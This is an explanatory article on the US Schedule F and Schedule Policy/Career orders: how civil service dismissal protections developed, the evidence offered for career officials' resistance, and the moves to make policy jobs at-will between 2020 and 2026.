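# Schedule F and the removal of civil service protections after perceived resistance

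## How civil service protection works and what counts as resistance

Schedule F was a class of US government jobs that President Donald Trump created by executive order in October 2020. It would have let agencies dismiss career staff in policy work at will, meaning without a stated cause and without appeal to an outside body. The order came amid reports that such staff were resisting his policies, and it is one example of how elected leaders respond when they think officials are resisting them. Governments can now face refusals from AI suppliers too. In 2026 the Pentagon shut out the AI company Anthropic after the company refused its contract terms, but nobody yet knows whether governments will treat AI suppliers that refuse as they have treated people.

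Government departments have political appointees, who come in with the elected leadership and normally leave with it, and career officials, who are hired on merit and stay when the leadership changes. A career lawyer or budget analyst may therefore serve presidents of both parties. In the United States, many career officials belong to the competitive service, which hires under common rules, and the top career managers form the Senior Executive Service. The rest of the system is the excepted service, for jobs where open competition is impractical or another way of recruiting works better. It has seven schedules, lettered A to G, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

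### From patronage to merit

Before 1883, federal jobs went mostly to supporters of the winning party under the spoils system. Appointees kept their posts by doing favors for the party, and graft and theft were common, according to *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), a history by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals by dismissed federal employees. In 1881, a man who believed his party owed him a job fatally shot President James Garfield. The killing prompted the Pendleton Act of 1883, which the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service* calls the first step toward a nonpartisan, professional service.

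The Pendleton Act required applicants for the jobs it covered to take open, competitive examinations. It also barred superiors from firing those employees for refusing to do political work, but otherwise they could still fire them without cause, and the employees had no right to appeal. According to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, the reformers deliberately left dismissal alone because they saw little risk of political firings as long as a boss could not give the vacancy to a campaign supporter. OPM gives this account in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule that set up the successor to Schedule F.

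In 1897, President William McKinley ordered that employees in jobs filled by examination be removed only for just cause and on written charges, but complaints of abuse continued. Senator Robert La Follette entered a number of these complaints into the Congressional Record in 1912. One concerned an efficient, newly promoted employee whose superiors fired him for telling the press about working conditions that had already killed four people. The examples persuaded Congress, although they came from an advocate and don't show how often such abuses occurred.

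The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 put into statute the rule that an agency could remove someone from the classified service, as the competitive service was then called, only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service". The agency had to give written reasons and time for a written reply, but it did not have to hold a hearing. The Civil Service Commission, which oversaw the system, checked only that the agency had followed the required steps, and no one outside the agency reviewed whether the cause was a good one.

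Federal employees gained the right to appeal outside their agencies in stages. Congress let veterans appeal to the Civil Service Commission in 1944, and in 1948 it made the Commission's rulings binding on agencies, which had often disregarded them. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board, President John Kennedy extended the same rights to the rest of the competitive service in 1962, but the Office of Personnel Management dates full outside review for non-veterans to the 1970s. Boyd (2022), in *A Look Back on the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978*, names Watergate as the immediate catalyst for that act, the last big overhaul of the civil service.

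The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 kept merit hiring and replaced a patchwork of dismissal rules with a single procedure of notice, reply and appeal. It created the MSPB to hear the appeals. Under the act, a dismissal cannot stand if it resulted from a "prohibited personnel practice", such as discrimination or retaliation against a whistleblower. The procedure does not cover excepted-service jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", which OPM calls policy-influencing positions. Congress kept this exception in 1990 when it gave most other excepted-service employees the right to appeal. Until 2020, presidents had applied the exception only to political appointees, but Schedule F depended on applying it to career officials as well.

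The MSPB and OPM mostly agree on the events but draw opposite lessons from them. The MSPB holds that experience showed a merit system needs consistent review of dismissals. OPM argues that outside appeals are a late addition to the merit service, which ran for six decades without them. OPM is right that the Pendleton Act did not include such appeals. But the years from 1883 to 1912 are poor evidence that merit hiring protects officials by itself, because two presidents and then Congress added rules on dismissal during that period.

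### A dismissal, step by step

Suppose a department wants to dismiss an analyst for misconduct. She is in the competitive service and has finished her probationary year, so chapter 75 of title 5 of the US Code governs the dismissal process.

The department must first give her written notice with specific reasons, at least 30 days before the removal takes effect. If it has reasonable cause to suspect her of a crime that carries a prison sentence, it can act in as little as seven days. She has at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, with affidavits and documents, and she may bring a lawyer at her own expense. An official then decides and gives written reasons, but may not rely on important new material that she has had no chance to answer. In *Ward v. U.S. Postal Service* (2011), the deciding official had talked to four managers about the employee's earlier conduct without telling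 the employee. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the MSPB's decisions, held that the MSPB could not excuse this kind of constitutional violation as harmless.

Once the removal takes effect, the analyst can appeal to the MSPB. An administrative judge hears the case first, the three-member board can review the judge's decision, and she can then appeal to the Federal Circuit. She has a right to a hearing and to "discovery", a phase for collecting more information, according to Federal News Network's *OPM tees up more changes for probationary federal employees* (2025). The department has to show that the charge is more likely true than not, and that the penalty falls within "tolerable limits of reasonableness". For decades the Board judged penalties against twelve factors from a 1981 case. Under MSPB's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct*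 (2026), it weighs the circumstances as a whole in appeals filed since early October 2026. Even if the department proves the charge, it loses if the analyst can show that a procedural error affected the outcome or that the real motive was a prohibited one.

The department can use chapter 43 of the same title for poor work, but not for misconduct. Under that chapter, it needs only enough evidence that a reasonable person could have reached its conclusion, and the MSPB does not review the penalty. The MSPB took an average of 109 days to process first-stage appeals of all kinds in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to an OPM figure in FedManager's *OPM Proposes Taking Over Key Federal Employee Appeals*.

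An agency can remove an official in an at-will job without notice, a chance to reply or written reasons, and she cannot appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). She cannot take the same complaint to an ordinary federal court either, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 is the only route for contesting such actions. Policy-influencing positions also fall outside the statute on prohibited personnel practices, so the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates those practices, cannot use it to intervene. Agencies that use Schedule Policy/Career, Trump's 2025 name for Schedule F, must instead write and enforce their own rules against the same practices.

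The Constitution does not make up for missing statutory protections. James Loudermill worked for the Cleveland school board, which fired him for hiding a felony conviction without giving him a chance to respond. In his case, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that when the law requires cause for dismissal, the Constitution entitles the employee to hear the charge and answer it before being fired. But a government may make a job at-will, in which case it does not have to show cause or provide this process. A president's classification of a job can therefore determine whether the employee has these rights.

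Since the summer of 2026, even protected employees can also lose their jobs if OPM finds them unsuitable because of their conduct after appointment, under its *Final Rule on Suitability and Fitness* (2026). This process is outside chapter 75, as Government Executive (2026) reported. FedManager's *New OPM Rule Makes It Easier to Remove Federal Employees* quotes OPM's view that it was illogical for the government to be able to bar an applicant for past misconduct more easily than it could remove an employee for the same behavior. OPM has also taken over appeals in these cases, along with those over layoffs and probationary dismissals. In its guide to the new system, OPM (2026) promises to insulate its adjudicators from anyone involved in the dismissal. OPM will decide most cases on the written record, and its director can reopen a decision before it becomes final.

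### Five kinds of conduct called resistance

The mildest form of resistance is candid objection, in which an official tells a superior that a plan is unwise or unworkable but carries it out if the superior insists. Trump's 2025 order leaves room for this, since career staff in the new schedule need not "personally or politically support" the president or his policies, though they must "faithfully implement" those policies to the best of their ability.

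Employees can still lose their jobs for speaking up. A Transportation Security Administration screener told a senior manager that the screener's supervisor was endangering air safety. A few days later the supervisor reported the screener for inattention, and the agency removed him. In 2014 the Merit Systems Protection Board found that the disclosure had contributed to the removal and ordered the agency to cancel it. The board noted that colleagues with similar lapses who had reported nothing kept their jobs.

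Refusing an order that officials think is illegal goes further, because they openly decline to act. Federal law forbids reprisal against most employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but this protection doesn't cover people in policy-influencing positions. The 2025 executive order ties the duty to implement policy to the official's constitutional oath. But officials can be wrong about the law, so anyone who refuses an order risks a judge later deciding that it was legal.

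Some cases fall between objection and refusal. The Justice Department fired its pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, in 2025 because she refused to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun, according to Wagner (2026) in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*. Because a recommendation is a professional opinion, withholding one looks like a subordinate's candor, though a superior who wanted the recommendation might well see disobedience.

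It is hard to judge whether delay is resistance, because slow work can have innocent causes and careful work is often slow. For example, two executive orders advise agencies to give the public at least 60 days to comment on most proposed rules. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) allowed 32 days for its own rule on penalties, and responded to complaints by noting that the orders use words like "should" and "generally". An official who had insisted on 60 days could have cited both orders in support, but would also have delayed the leadership's rule by about four weeks.

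Leaking means giving internal information to outsiders, usually journalists. The employee in La Follette's example leaked, and few people now would call that obstruction. Other officials leak to embarrass a leader or to stop a policy before it is announced. The law protects some disclosures of wrongdoing as whistleblowing, so whether a leak is misconduct depends on what the official disclosed and to whom.

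Covert sabotage is the most serious of the five. The saboteur appears to comply while working to make the policy fail, for instance by withholding facts from political superiors or by drafting a regulation so badly that a court will strike it down. Superiors cannot overrule the saboteur's objection because they never hear it.

Obstruction and legitimate conduct can look much alike from the top of a department. A leader sees that a regulation is late or that a story is in the newspaper, and has to guess at the reason. As OPM points out, a president delegates power under hundreds of thousands of separate statutory provisions and cannot check how officials use each one. Leaders therefore respond to perceived resistance, meaning conduct they regard as obstruction, whether or not it was. Chapter 75 requires an agency to say what the official did and prove it, while at-will status lets the agency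 act on suspicion. That helps against a saboteur who leaves no proof, but officials who objected openly and in writing are the easiest to suspect and probably run the greater risk.

### Democratic control and impartial administration

Supporters of at-will status argue that voters choose a president, the Constitution gives that president the executive power, and unelected officials should not be able to block the president's policies. OPM quotes James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president, and from the president to the community. James Sherk, a leading advocate of this view, argues that removal protections can keep Americans from getting the policies they voted for, because career employees can pursue their own preferences without losing their jobs. In *Increasing Accountability in the Civil Service*, he also argues that the founders of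 the merit system wanted dismissal to be simple.

Defenders of the protections argue that officials can apply the law evenly to taxpayers, patients and companies, whatever their politics, only if they don't fear losing their jobs when a fair decision displeases someone powerful. Boyd calls the 1978 Act a guardrail against autocracy. According to the MSPB's 2015 history, due process is meant to protect whistleblowers, employees from the "wrong" party, scapegoats, and people whose bosses have misjudged them because of bad information.

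Supporters and critics of Schedule F both want hiring on merit, and both accept that officials must carry out lawful policies they dislike. They disagree about whether the leadership or somebody outside it should judge if a dismissal was deserved. Part of that dispute is factual, because outside review does little harm to democracy if managers can already remove people who obstruct. Trump's 2025 order cites Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) research in which only 41 percent of supervisors were confident that they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and 26 percent for poor performance. But agencies discharged more than 77,000 permanent full-time employees for conduct or performance between fiscal years 2000 and 2014, according to an MSPB count reported by Federal News Network. That is about 5,000 a year from a workforce of more than a million, or half a percent at most.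 Dismissal is therefore possible but rare. Neither figure shows how many of the people who stayed should have been dismissed, and neither separates out resistance to policy, the problem Schedule F was supposed to solve.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, that Congress may not stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, who must be able to remove the officers who wield it. The dissenters asked what this would mean for civil servants who exercise some of that power, but the majority did not answer. CRS's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists civil service tenure among the matters that the ruling may unsettle. The day after the ruling, the Court declined to hear a former MSPB member's challenge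 to her firing, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, which left in place a lower court's decision upholding the firing.

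## The 2020 Schedule F order, the resistance it cited, and its rescission

Schedule F grew out of a complaint by political appointees in Trump's first term that career officials were blocking policies they disliked. James Sherk often heard this complaint while working on the White House Domestic Policy Council from 2017 to 2021. He later interviewed former appointees and published their stories in the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*.

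### What the appointees reported

In one case, the Education Department wanted a rule giving due process to students accused of sexual misconduct under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. Sherk's witnesses told him that career staff submitted drafts that either departed from the department's aims or would never survive in court, so appointees wrote almost all of the rule themselves.

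The clearest refusals came from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. In 2018, appointees told the career deputy who ran its education section to advance an investigation of Yale University for discriminating against Asian-American applicants. The deputy disagreed with the case but complied. Two years later, the appointees drafted a complaint against Yale and asked the section for eight lawyers. All of its lawyers declined, so the department had to assemble a team from other offices. Career lawyers also refused to work on a suit against the University of Vermont Medical Center under a law that protects hospital staff who object to taking part in abortions, so appointees had to do most of the work themselves.

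Sherk argues that staff usually avoid refusing assignments outright, because refusal gives managers legal grounds to dismiss them. Instead, they accept the work and then take far longer than they need or produce something unusable. In fall 2017, a Labor Department unit of 10 to 15 people said that a priority rule it had been drafting since Trump took office would not be ready until March 2018. Appointees calculated that this came to one line of text per person per day, and one estimated that a competent private lawyer could finish the draft in two or three weeks. That estimate came from an appointee who was waiting for the draft, and lines per day is a crude measure of work that is largely research and legal analysis.

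In other stories, staff concealed what they did. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services got new advisory committee members around Trump's hiring freeze by crossing out their start dates and writing in January 19, 2017, the day before his inauguration. Regional staff of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, avoided recording decisions in a database so that headquarters would not notice certain cases. When appointees asked for a list of every case without a recorded decision, it included a tenth of the board's caseload, though some of those cases may have been undecided.

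The best-traced leak was of a draft order promoting traditional designs for federal buildings. Career lawyers at the General Services Administration, which oversees those buildings, reviewed the draft in December 2019, and the press had it by February. The agency found that one of the lawyers had given a paper copy to its chief architect, who scanned it, emailed it to outsiders and resigned a week later.

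Sherk names none of the appointees he interviewed. In a footnote, the America First Policy Institute says that the anonymity protects them, that Sherk knows they held senior policymaking posts, and that he heard many of the stories while he was in the White House. He does not give the accused officials' side. He also had a stake in the findings, because in January 2019, before he collected these interviews, he had pointed the White House Counsel's Office to the legal exception that Schedule F would later use.

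Some of Sherk's examples can also be read as open disagreement. Appointees asked a career lawyer for a memo justifying guidance that would let states drop the voting changes they had made during the pandemic. The lawyer wrote that the law did not support the guidance. Sherk counts this as unacceptable work, and adds that the Supreme Court later took the opposite view of the law by six votes to three. But a lawyer who tells his superiors in writing that he thinks a policy is illegal is objecting candidly, even if he turns out to be wrong.

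In his summary, Sherk blames a "significant minority" of career officials for the resistance. Almost every appointee he interviewed described career staff who worked diligently, and several recalled liberals who argued against a policy and then carried it out faithfully. He is harsher in the body of the report, where he says faithful staff make up "either a majority or near-majority" in most agencies and describes the vast majority at the Civil Rights Division and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as apparently hostile. He gives no counts to support either description.

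### OPM's list and the objections to it

In the February 2026 rule that set up Schedule Policy/Career, OPM made its own case that resistance existed, under the heading "Bureaucratic Resistance Is Evident". About 94 percent of the 40,500 public comments on the proposed rule had opposed it, and at least 13 commenters objected that OPM had not shown widespread resistance.

Much of the list dates from 2025, so it cannot have prompted the 2020 order. Staff at the US African Development Foundation, a small aid agency, refused to let Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, into their building. Someone leaked a draft of the rule itself on the day that OPM briefed other agencies about it. An administrative judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, emailed the whole agency to say that she would not help carry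 out "the recent illegal executive orders".

OPM presents the judge as refusing presidential directives purely because of her personal views. Commenters replied that she thought the orders were illegal. OPM answered that she had cited no precedent or pending case, and that line employees have no authority to decide for themselves whether a policy is constitutional. OPM has a point about authority, but its account of her motive is hard to reconcile with the word "illegal" in her email. OPM also does not identify any assignment she later refused.

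Commenters made a similar complaint about examples in which employees only talked about resisting. After the 2024 election, an EPA employee told the *Washington Post* that she and her colleagues were working out how to stop the new administration from undoing Biden's environmental rules. An undercover journalist recorded a White House pandemic-office employee saying that career staff "slow-walk" initiatives they dislike. OPM replied that it is normal to act on what people say they will do. Stated plans are a fair reason for a manager to be watchful, but they are weak evidence of how often people carry them out.

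In older press reports, obstruction can be hard to distinguish from ordinary administration. OPM cites a 2017 Bloomberg article reporting that State Department staff preserved development programs by relabeling them, and that Pentagon staff delayed reversing an Obama-era directive by reviewing the policies involved. One commenter said the article described employees who were following legal requirements, running offices that had no appointees yet, or giving candid advice, but OPM disagreed. The relabeling does look like evasion if the staff hid it from their superiors, but a review may be either stalling or normal care before a policy change.

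OPM also cites a 1988 study by the political scientist B. Dan Wood, who found that EPA staff moved clean-air enforcement in the opposite direction from the Reagan administration's goals. A commenter pointed out that the agency had no Senate-confirmed head at the time and that Reagan later changed his policy. OPM answered that the agency had an acting head, and that Wood observed the staff's preference for regulation still working against the administration after the Senate confirmed a permanent head.

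Two items on the list are better supported because they rest on official records. In the first, the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which oversees relations between agencies and unions, publicly rebuked one of its own career regional directors for "willful noncompliance" with an earlier order. OPM places this in Trump's first term, but the decisions it cites date from 2022, and the order came from the Authority, not the president. The second item, a set of NLRB emails released under the Freedom of Information Act, is good evidence of attitudes but weaker evidence of what anyone did. In one email, a former employee praised "the brave resistance" of career staff to Trump's general counsel.

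OPM supports the Title IX story with a comment from the Education Department, which said that career employees would not constructively help to draft the rule. OPM treats this comment as conclusive. A department's formal statement carries more weight than an anonymous interview, but Trump's appointees were running the department again when it commented, so the comment adds little independent support.

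The most damaging objection came from a commenter who said OPM had not cited one case in which managers met actual resistance, tried the existing dismissal procedures and found they could not use them. OPM replied that widespread resistance proves the existing tools are insufficient. That doesn't follow, because resistance would also persist if managers seldom tried those tools. OPM added that it would defer to the president's judgment even if the evidence had not convinced it, so the rule did not really depend on the list.

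A commenter and OPM both claimed support from Marissa Martino Golden's *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), a study of the Reagan years. The commenter cited it to show that career officials generally follow the president's agenda. OPM agreed that most do, but pointed to Golden's accounts of employees who leaked to the press because they disliked a policy. Golden described the career service as "neither entirely responsive nor entirely resistant", which is consistent with both readings and does not show how often employees resisted.

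### Resistance by Trump's own appointees

Trump blamed a "deep state" of career officials for obstructing him. In *President Trump and the Shallow State*, Pfiffner (2022) concludes that the most visible resistance came from Trump's own appointees.

In September 2017, the economic adviser Gary Cohn took from Trump's desk a letter that would have ended the trade agreement with South Korea. When Trump asked for another draft, Cohn and the staff secretary, Rob Porter, did not write one. Defense Secretary James Mattis waited for a formal White House directive before acting on the ban on transgender recruits that Trump had announced on Twitter. White House Counsel Donald McGahn refused to have Special Counsel Robert Mueller removed. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen would not carry out a plan to arrest thousands of immigrants in major cities, because she thought it badly prepared, and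 Trump fired her.

Pfiffner accepts that some career officials probably violated the spirit of neutrality, but judges their resistance less effective and less blatant than that of political appointees. But his article is about appointees and does not measure what career staff did. Cabinet secretaries also work close to the president and to reporters, so their defiance is easier to see. Many of the stories come from journalists' books and from memoirs, and memoirists may overstate their own resistance. Mueller's report gives the stories some independent support, since it found that Trump's efforts to influence the Russia investigation mostly failed because people around him declined to carry out his orders.

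This resistance is relevant to Schedule F because the appointees were already at-will. Trump could have fired Cohn and Mattis at any time, and they obstructed him anyway. At-will status did let Trump replace people quickly. Turnover in the 65 most senior posts in the Executive Office of the President reached 92 percent over his term. Career officials may react differently, since many of them have more to lose from a dismissal than a former general or banker does. But the appointees' record is a reason to doubt that the threat of dismissal alone prevents resistance.

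### How common each kind of resistance was

The sociologists Jaime Kucinskas and Yvonne Zylan questioned career officials more systematically than anyone cited above, conducting 127 interviews at the start, middle and end of Trump's first term. According to Hamilton College (2024), where Kucinskas teaches, they found widespread unhappiness with the administration, but most officials "largely sought to comply at work".

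Kucinskas told Grossmann, in *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*, that the sample consisted of 66 career officials and contractors and 11 former employees, with clusters at contentious agencies such as the EPA and the State Department. The researchers found a few of them at protest marches, and none was a Republican. Such a sample should contain more resisters than the workforce as a whole, yet Kucinskas recalled only about five people who had resisted openly. People may not admit to a stranger that they sabotaged a policy, though, and the study was not designed to produce a rate for the whole government.

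Candid objection seems to have been common, and Sherk's own witnesses praised it. Open refusal was rare across the government but frequent in a few offices. Sherk reports that only about a dozen lawyers in the Civil Rights Division, mostly appointees, would work on certain issues, out of more than 400 lawyers and other professionals. Even if he exaggerates, that was a serious problem for the division's leaders. In Kucinskas's sample, one lawyer refused to sign a document that someone had edited to state the opposite of her view, and told appointees that what one of them wanted was illegal. A more senior Republican appointee was protecting her at the time.

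Deliberate delay is much harder to judge. Sherk's witnesses describe it constantly, but few of Kucinskas's interviewees reported doing it, and she thought it went against their professional culture. A 2021 study by Feinstein and Wood, which Sherk cites, found that agencies with liberal staff and conservative leaders issue fewer policy changes and take longer over them. Deliberate delay would produce that pattern, but so would leaders who distrust their staff and don't consult them. Kucinskas also heard a great deal about unclear instructions and appointees fighting each other. The delays were probably real, but nobody has shown how many were deliberate.

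Leaks happened often. Kucinskas's interviewees believed that some came from appointees, and complained that appointees also used the word "leak" for information that was already public. Usually, no one can tell who was responsible for a leak without an investigation like the one at the General Services Administration.

Covert sabotage, such as the altered hiring dates, has the fewest documented cases, and successful sabotage goes undocumented. Some of Kucinskas's interviewees said they did something similar but milder, renaming climate projects so that appointees would not reject them, though others said they changed their vocabulary for every new administration.

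The evidence therefore supports Sherk's narrower claim that a minority of career staff obstructed policy and a few offices had a severe problem. It does not support OPM's description of resistance as widespread, at least if "widespread" means common in most agencies.

### What Executive Order 13957 did

Trump signed the order on October 21, 2020, less than two weeks before he lost the presidential election. In the text published in the Federal Register as *Creating Schedule F in the Excepted Service* (2020), he cited poor performance as the reason for it. He wrote that senior officials had reported long delays and substandard work on important projects, "such as drafting and issuing regulations", but he did not mention resistance. Appointees described similar problems to Sherk but also alleged bad faith.

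The order depended on the statutory exception for policy-influencing positions. Schedule C, the existing schedule for political appointees, covered confidential or policy-determining jobs whose holders normally leave with the president. Trump used the statute's full wording, which adds policy-making and policy-advocating jobs, and applied it to jobs that do not normally change hands after an election. He found that good administration required exempting these jobs from both competitive hiring and chapter 75, the main dismissal procedure.

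Each agency head had to complete a preliminary review of jobs within 90 days and a full review within 210 days, then repeat the review every year. For most jobs, the agency head had to petition OPM and explain in writing why each one belonged in Schedule F, and OPM's director decided. If a statute had already taken a job out of the competitive service, the agency head could decide alone and publish the result.

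Trump listed duties that agencies should look for. Some plainly involved policy, such as drafting regulations or having substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. Others were much broader, including supervising attorneys and negotiating with unions. An employee could also qualify by "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished proposals while regularly working with a sufficiently well-paid appointee. Read literally, that covers an assistant who passes draft regulations around an office.

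Employees whose jobs moved to Schedule F would have lost the protections of chapter 75, and only their agency's own rules would have protected them from prohibited personnel practices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out in *Agency Responses and Perspectives on Former Executive Order* (2022) that an employee with a complaint might then have had to take it to the agency that had dismissed them.

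The order would also have let agencies hire people without a competitive examination and required them to favor veterans only "as far as administratively feasible". Supporters told GAO that these changes could speed up recruitment and bring in people committed to the president's program. Critics feared that agencies would choose loyal applicants over competent ones. Schedule F would have loosened the rules for both hiring and dismissal, whereas the reformers of 1883 had relied on strict hiring rules to prevent abuse of easy dismissal.

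### How far agencies got

Russell Vought was the first agency head to act on the order. He directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and reviews regulations. A former OPM official told GAO that the administration wanted OMB to set an example for other agencies, though career staff at OMB understood that their leaders simply wanted to comply with the order.

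OMB sent OPM a list of 129 positions on November 20, 2020, and added 11 more on January 5, 2021. Three days later, OPM approved 136 of the 140 and rejected four trainee positions. Many people can hold the same position, so the approved list covered 415 employees, or 68 percent of OMB's workforce by GAO's count.

Early press reports gave a higher share. In November 2020, Government Executive (2020) relayed a Real Clear Politics story that Vought had marked 88 percent of the staff, or 425 employees, for conversion. GAO's count of affected jobs is almost the same, but its figures imply a staff of about 610, while the press figures imply about 480. GAO's 68 percent is the better figure because GAO had the petitions and counted the jobs that OPM finally approved.

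OMB proposed moving a very large share of its staff into Schedule F. About 87 percent of the affected employees were at grade 13 or above on the federal pay scale, which usually means specialized experience and considerable responsibility, but the list included employees as low as grade 9. Three quarters of those listed worked in program examination, digital services or policy analysis. OMB included the deputy administrator of its Digital Service, for example, reasoning that the holder advised OMB's leaders and White House officials. Nearly everyone at OMB advises senior officials, and one person GAO interviewed argued that this made the office unrepresentative of the rest of the government.

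Responses elsewhere varied widely:

| Agency | What it did by January 2021 |
|---|---|
| OMB | Won approval to move 415 employees, or 68 percent of its staff |
| US International Boundary and Water Commission | Asked to move five employees, or 2 percent of its staff; received no answer in time |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Identified more than half of its positions in a draft |
| EPA, OPM, Federal Trade Commission, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Each identified about 10 percent of positions or fewer |
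| Treasury, National Endowment for the Humanities | Had identified no positions but had not finished reviewing |
| Six other agencies | Told OPM that they had no suitable positions or did not need the new powers |

This is partly because the agencies do different work and partly because the criteria were loose. At one agency, the head of personnel concluded that only senior managers qualified. The agency's leaders thought the criteria were broader and ordered a second review, which added lower-grade jobs. Many of the people GAO interviewed thought Schedule F could eventually have reached hundreds of thousands of employees, while others expected it to stay small, and the text of the order allowed either outcome.

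When agencies asked whether employees would keep their competitive status after a move or have to serve a new probationary period, OPM's answers were still "under consideration". MSPB officials expected appeals, possibly including constitutional claims, from employees who lost their protections mid-career.

No agency completed a transfer of positions into Schedule F. After OPM approved OMB's list, the office responsible for the paperwork was busy preparing for the new administration, and OMB's incoming leaders stopped the work on January 20, 2021. The first version of Schedule F therefore provides no evidence about whether at-will status makes career officials more obedient or more timid.

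### Revocation and the rule meant to slow a revival

President Joe Biden revoked the order on January 22, 2021, two days after taking office and three months after Trump had signed it. In Executive Order 14003, published by the White House as *Executive Order Protecting the Federal Workforce* (2021), he called Schedule F unnecessary to good administration and argued that it undermined the merit principles that had replaced the spoils system. According to a Congressional Research Service text reprinted by FEDweek, he told agencies to suspend or rescind any rules or guidance they had begun in order to implement Schedule F.

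Biden left the statutory exception in place, so a later president could again decide that career jobs fell within it. Several people GAO interviewed in 2022 said a future administration might bring Schedule F back.

In April 2024, OPM tried to make that harder with a regulation. According to OPM's 2026 rule, the regulation defined policy-influencing positions as political appointments only, which would have kept career jobs out of the category. It also let employees keep their dismissal protections if an agency moved their jobs into such a schedule, and it set procedures for such moves, including an appeal to the MSPB.

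OPM based its 2024 regulation on reading the statute's phrase about policy jobs as a term of art for political appointees. Under Trump, OPM later rejected that reading, arguing that the phrase describes duties, whoever performs them, and that the president could in any case turn a career job into a political one. It also relied on a 1994 amendment to the law on prohibited personnel practices, which in its view implies that a president can reclassify a job while someone is in it. In 2024, OPM had said that the amendment affects only claims about prohibited practices, not dismissal procedure.

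A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but an agency that wants to repeal a regulation must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. OPM proposed repealing the 2024 regulation in April 2025 and issued the final version of the repeal in February 2026. It took effect on March 9, more than 13 months after Trump returned to office. The 2024 regulation probably accounts for some of the delay, though OPM would have needed time to build the new schedule anyway.

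An OPM regulation could only delay the return of Schedule F, because OPM answers to the president. A new director can adopt a different reading of the statute by following the same steps as the last one. To prevent its return for longer, Congress would have had to rewrite the exception in the statute.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump reinstated the 2020 order "with full force and effect" and renamed Schedule F "Schedule Policy/Career" (Federal Register, 2025). He also directed that the old order be treated as issued that day, which gave agencies a new period to choose which jobs to move into the schedule.

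## Schedule Policy/Career, 2025 to 2026

Trump revived Schedule F on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14171, and added a standard of conduct that the 2020 order lacked. Career officials in the schedule must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability", and an agency can dismiss them for failing to do so, as the law professor Nick Bednar explains in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

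The clause adds little to a manager's legal power over at-will employees and serves mainly as guidance on whom to dismiss. OPM was blunter in its February 2026 rule, saying the rule would let agencies quickly remove people who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

An official who argues against a policy and then carries it out has met the standard. The standard is harder to apply to the cases appointees described to Sherk, in which they suspected that officials were deliberately drafting slowly or producing unusable drafts. Agencies can act on that suspicion without proving it if the official is in the new schedule.

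Trump's 2025 order also nullified the parts of Biden's 2024 regulation that relied on powers delegated by the president. A week later, OPM told agencies to start reviewing their jobs and submit lists by April 20, 2025. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, describes this request in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* (2026) and says the agency kept accepting lists after the deadline.

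### The rule of February 2026

OPM took comments on its proposed rule for 45 days in spring 2025. Of the 40,500 comments, 94 percent opposed the rule and 5 percent supported it. Commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so these figures are a poor guide to general opinion. OPM published the final rule on February 6, 2026. According to Kupor, OPM strengthened the provisions on merit hiring and veterans' preference in response to the comments, but it did not restore the right to appeal.

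The rule makes jobs at-will by drawing on three parts of the law. Chapter 75 and the statute on prohibited personnel practices already exempt policy-influencing positions in the excepted service. Chapter 43, on poor performance, has no such exemption, but Congress let OPM create exemptions by regulation, as CRS explains. OPM used that power to exclude every policy-influencing position in the excepted service. Classifying a job as policy-influencing therefore removes all three protections from whoever holds it.

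### How a job moves and what its holder loses

For example, a career official at GS-15, the highest grade on the General Schedule (the main federal pay scale), might run an office that drafts regulations. If her agency head reviews her duties and decides that they influence policy, the agency head petitions OPM's director with a written explanation. The director can then recommend the job to the president, who places it in Schedule Policy/Career by executive order. Jobs can come from the competitive service and from schedules A, B and D of the excepted service, but not from the Senior Executive Service.

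Employees have no formal chance to object to reclassification at any stage. In June 2026, Trump gave agencies seven days to tell employees that their jobs had been moved to Schedule Policy/Career. In the memo *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), Kupor told agencies to date the paperwork June 3, the day Trump signed the order. An employee could therefore learn of the change up to a week after losing her protections.

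| | Ordinary career job | Schedule Policy/Career |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for misconduct | Notice, reply and written reasons under chapter 75 | No statutory procedure |
| Dismissal for poor work | Notice and reply under chapter 43 | No statutory procedure |
| Appeal | MSPB, then the Federal Circuit | None |
| Reprisal against a whistleblower | Office of Special Counsel investigates | The employee's own agency investigates |
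| Filling the job | Merit hiring, with preference for veterans | Same |
| Layoffs | OPM's layoff rules | Same |

Losing the outside investigation most affects employees who report wrongdoing. OPM gave agencies 30 days from the rule's effective date to adopt their own policies against reprisal, but the leaders who ordered a dismissal may also control the office that investigates it. According to the American Institute of Physics, Everett Kelley, president of the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) union, predicted that staff would be afraid to report waste and fraud.

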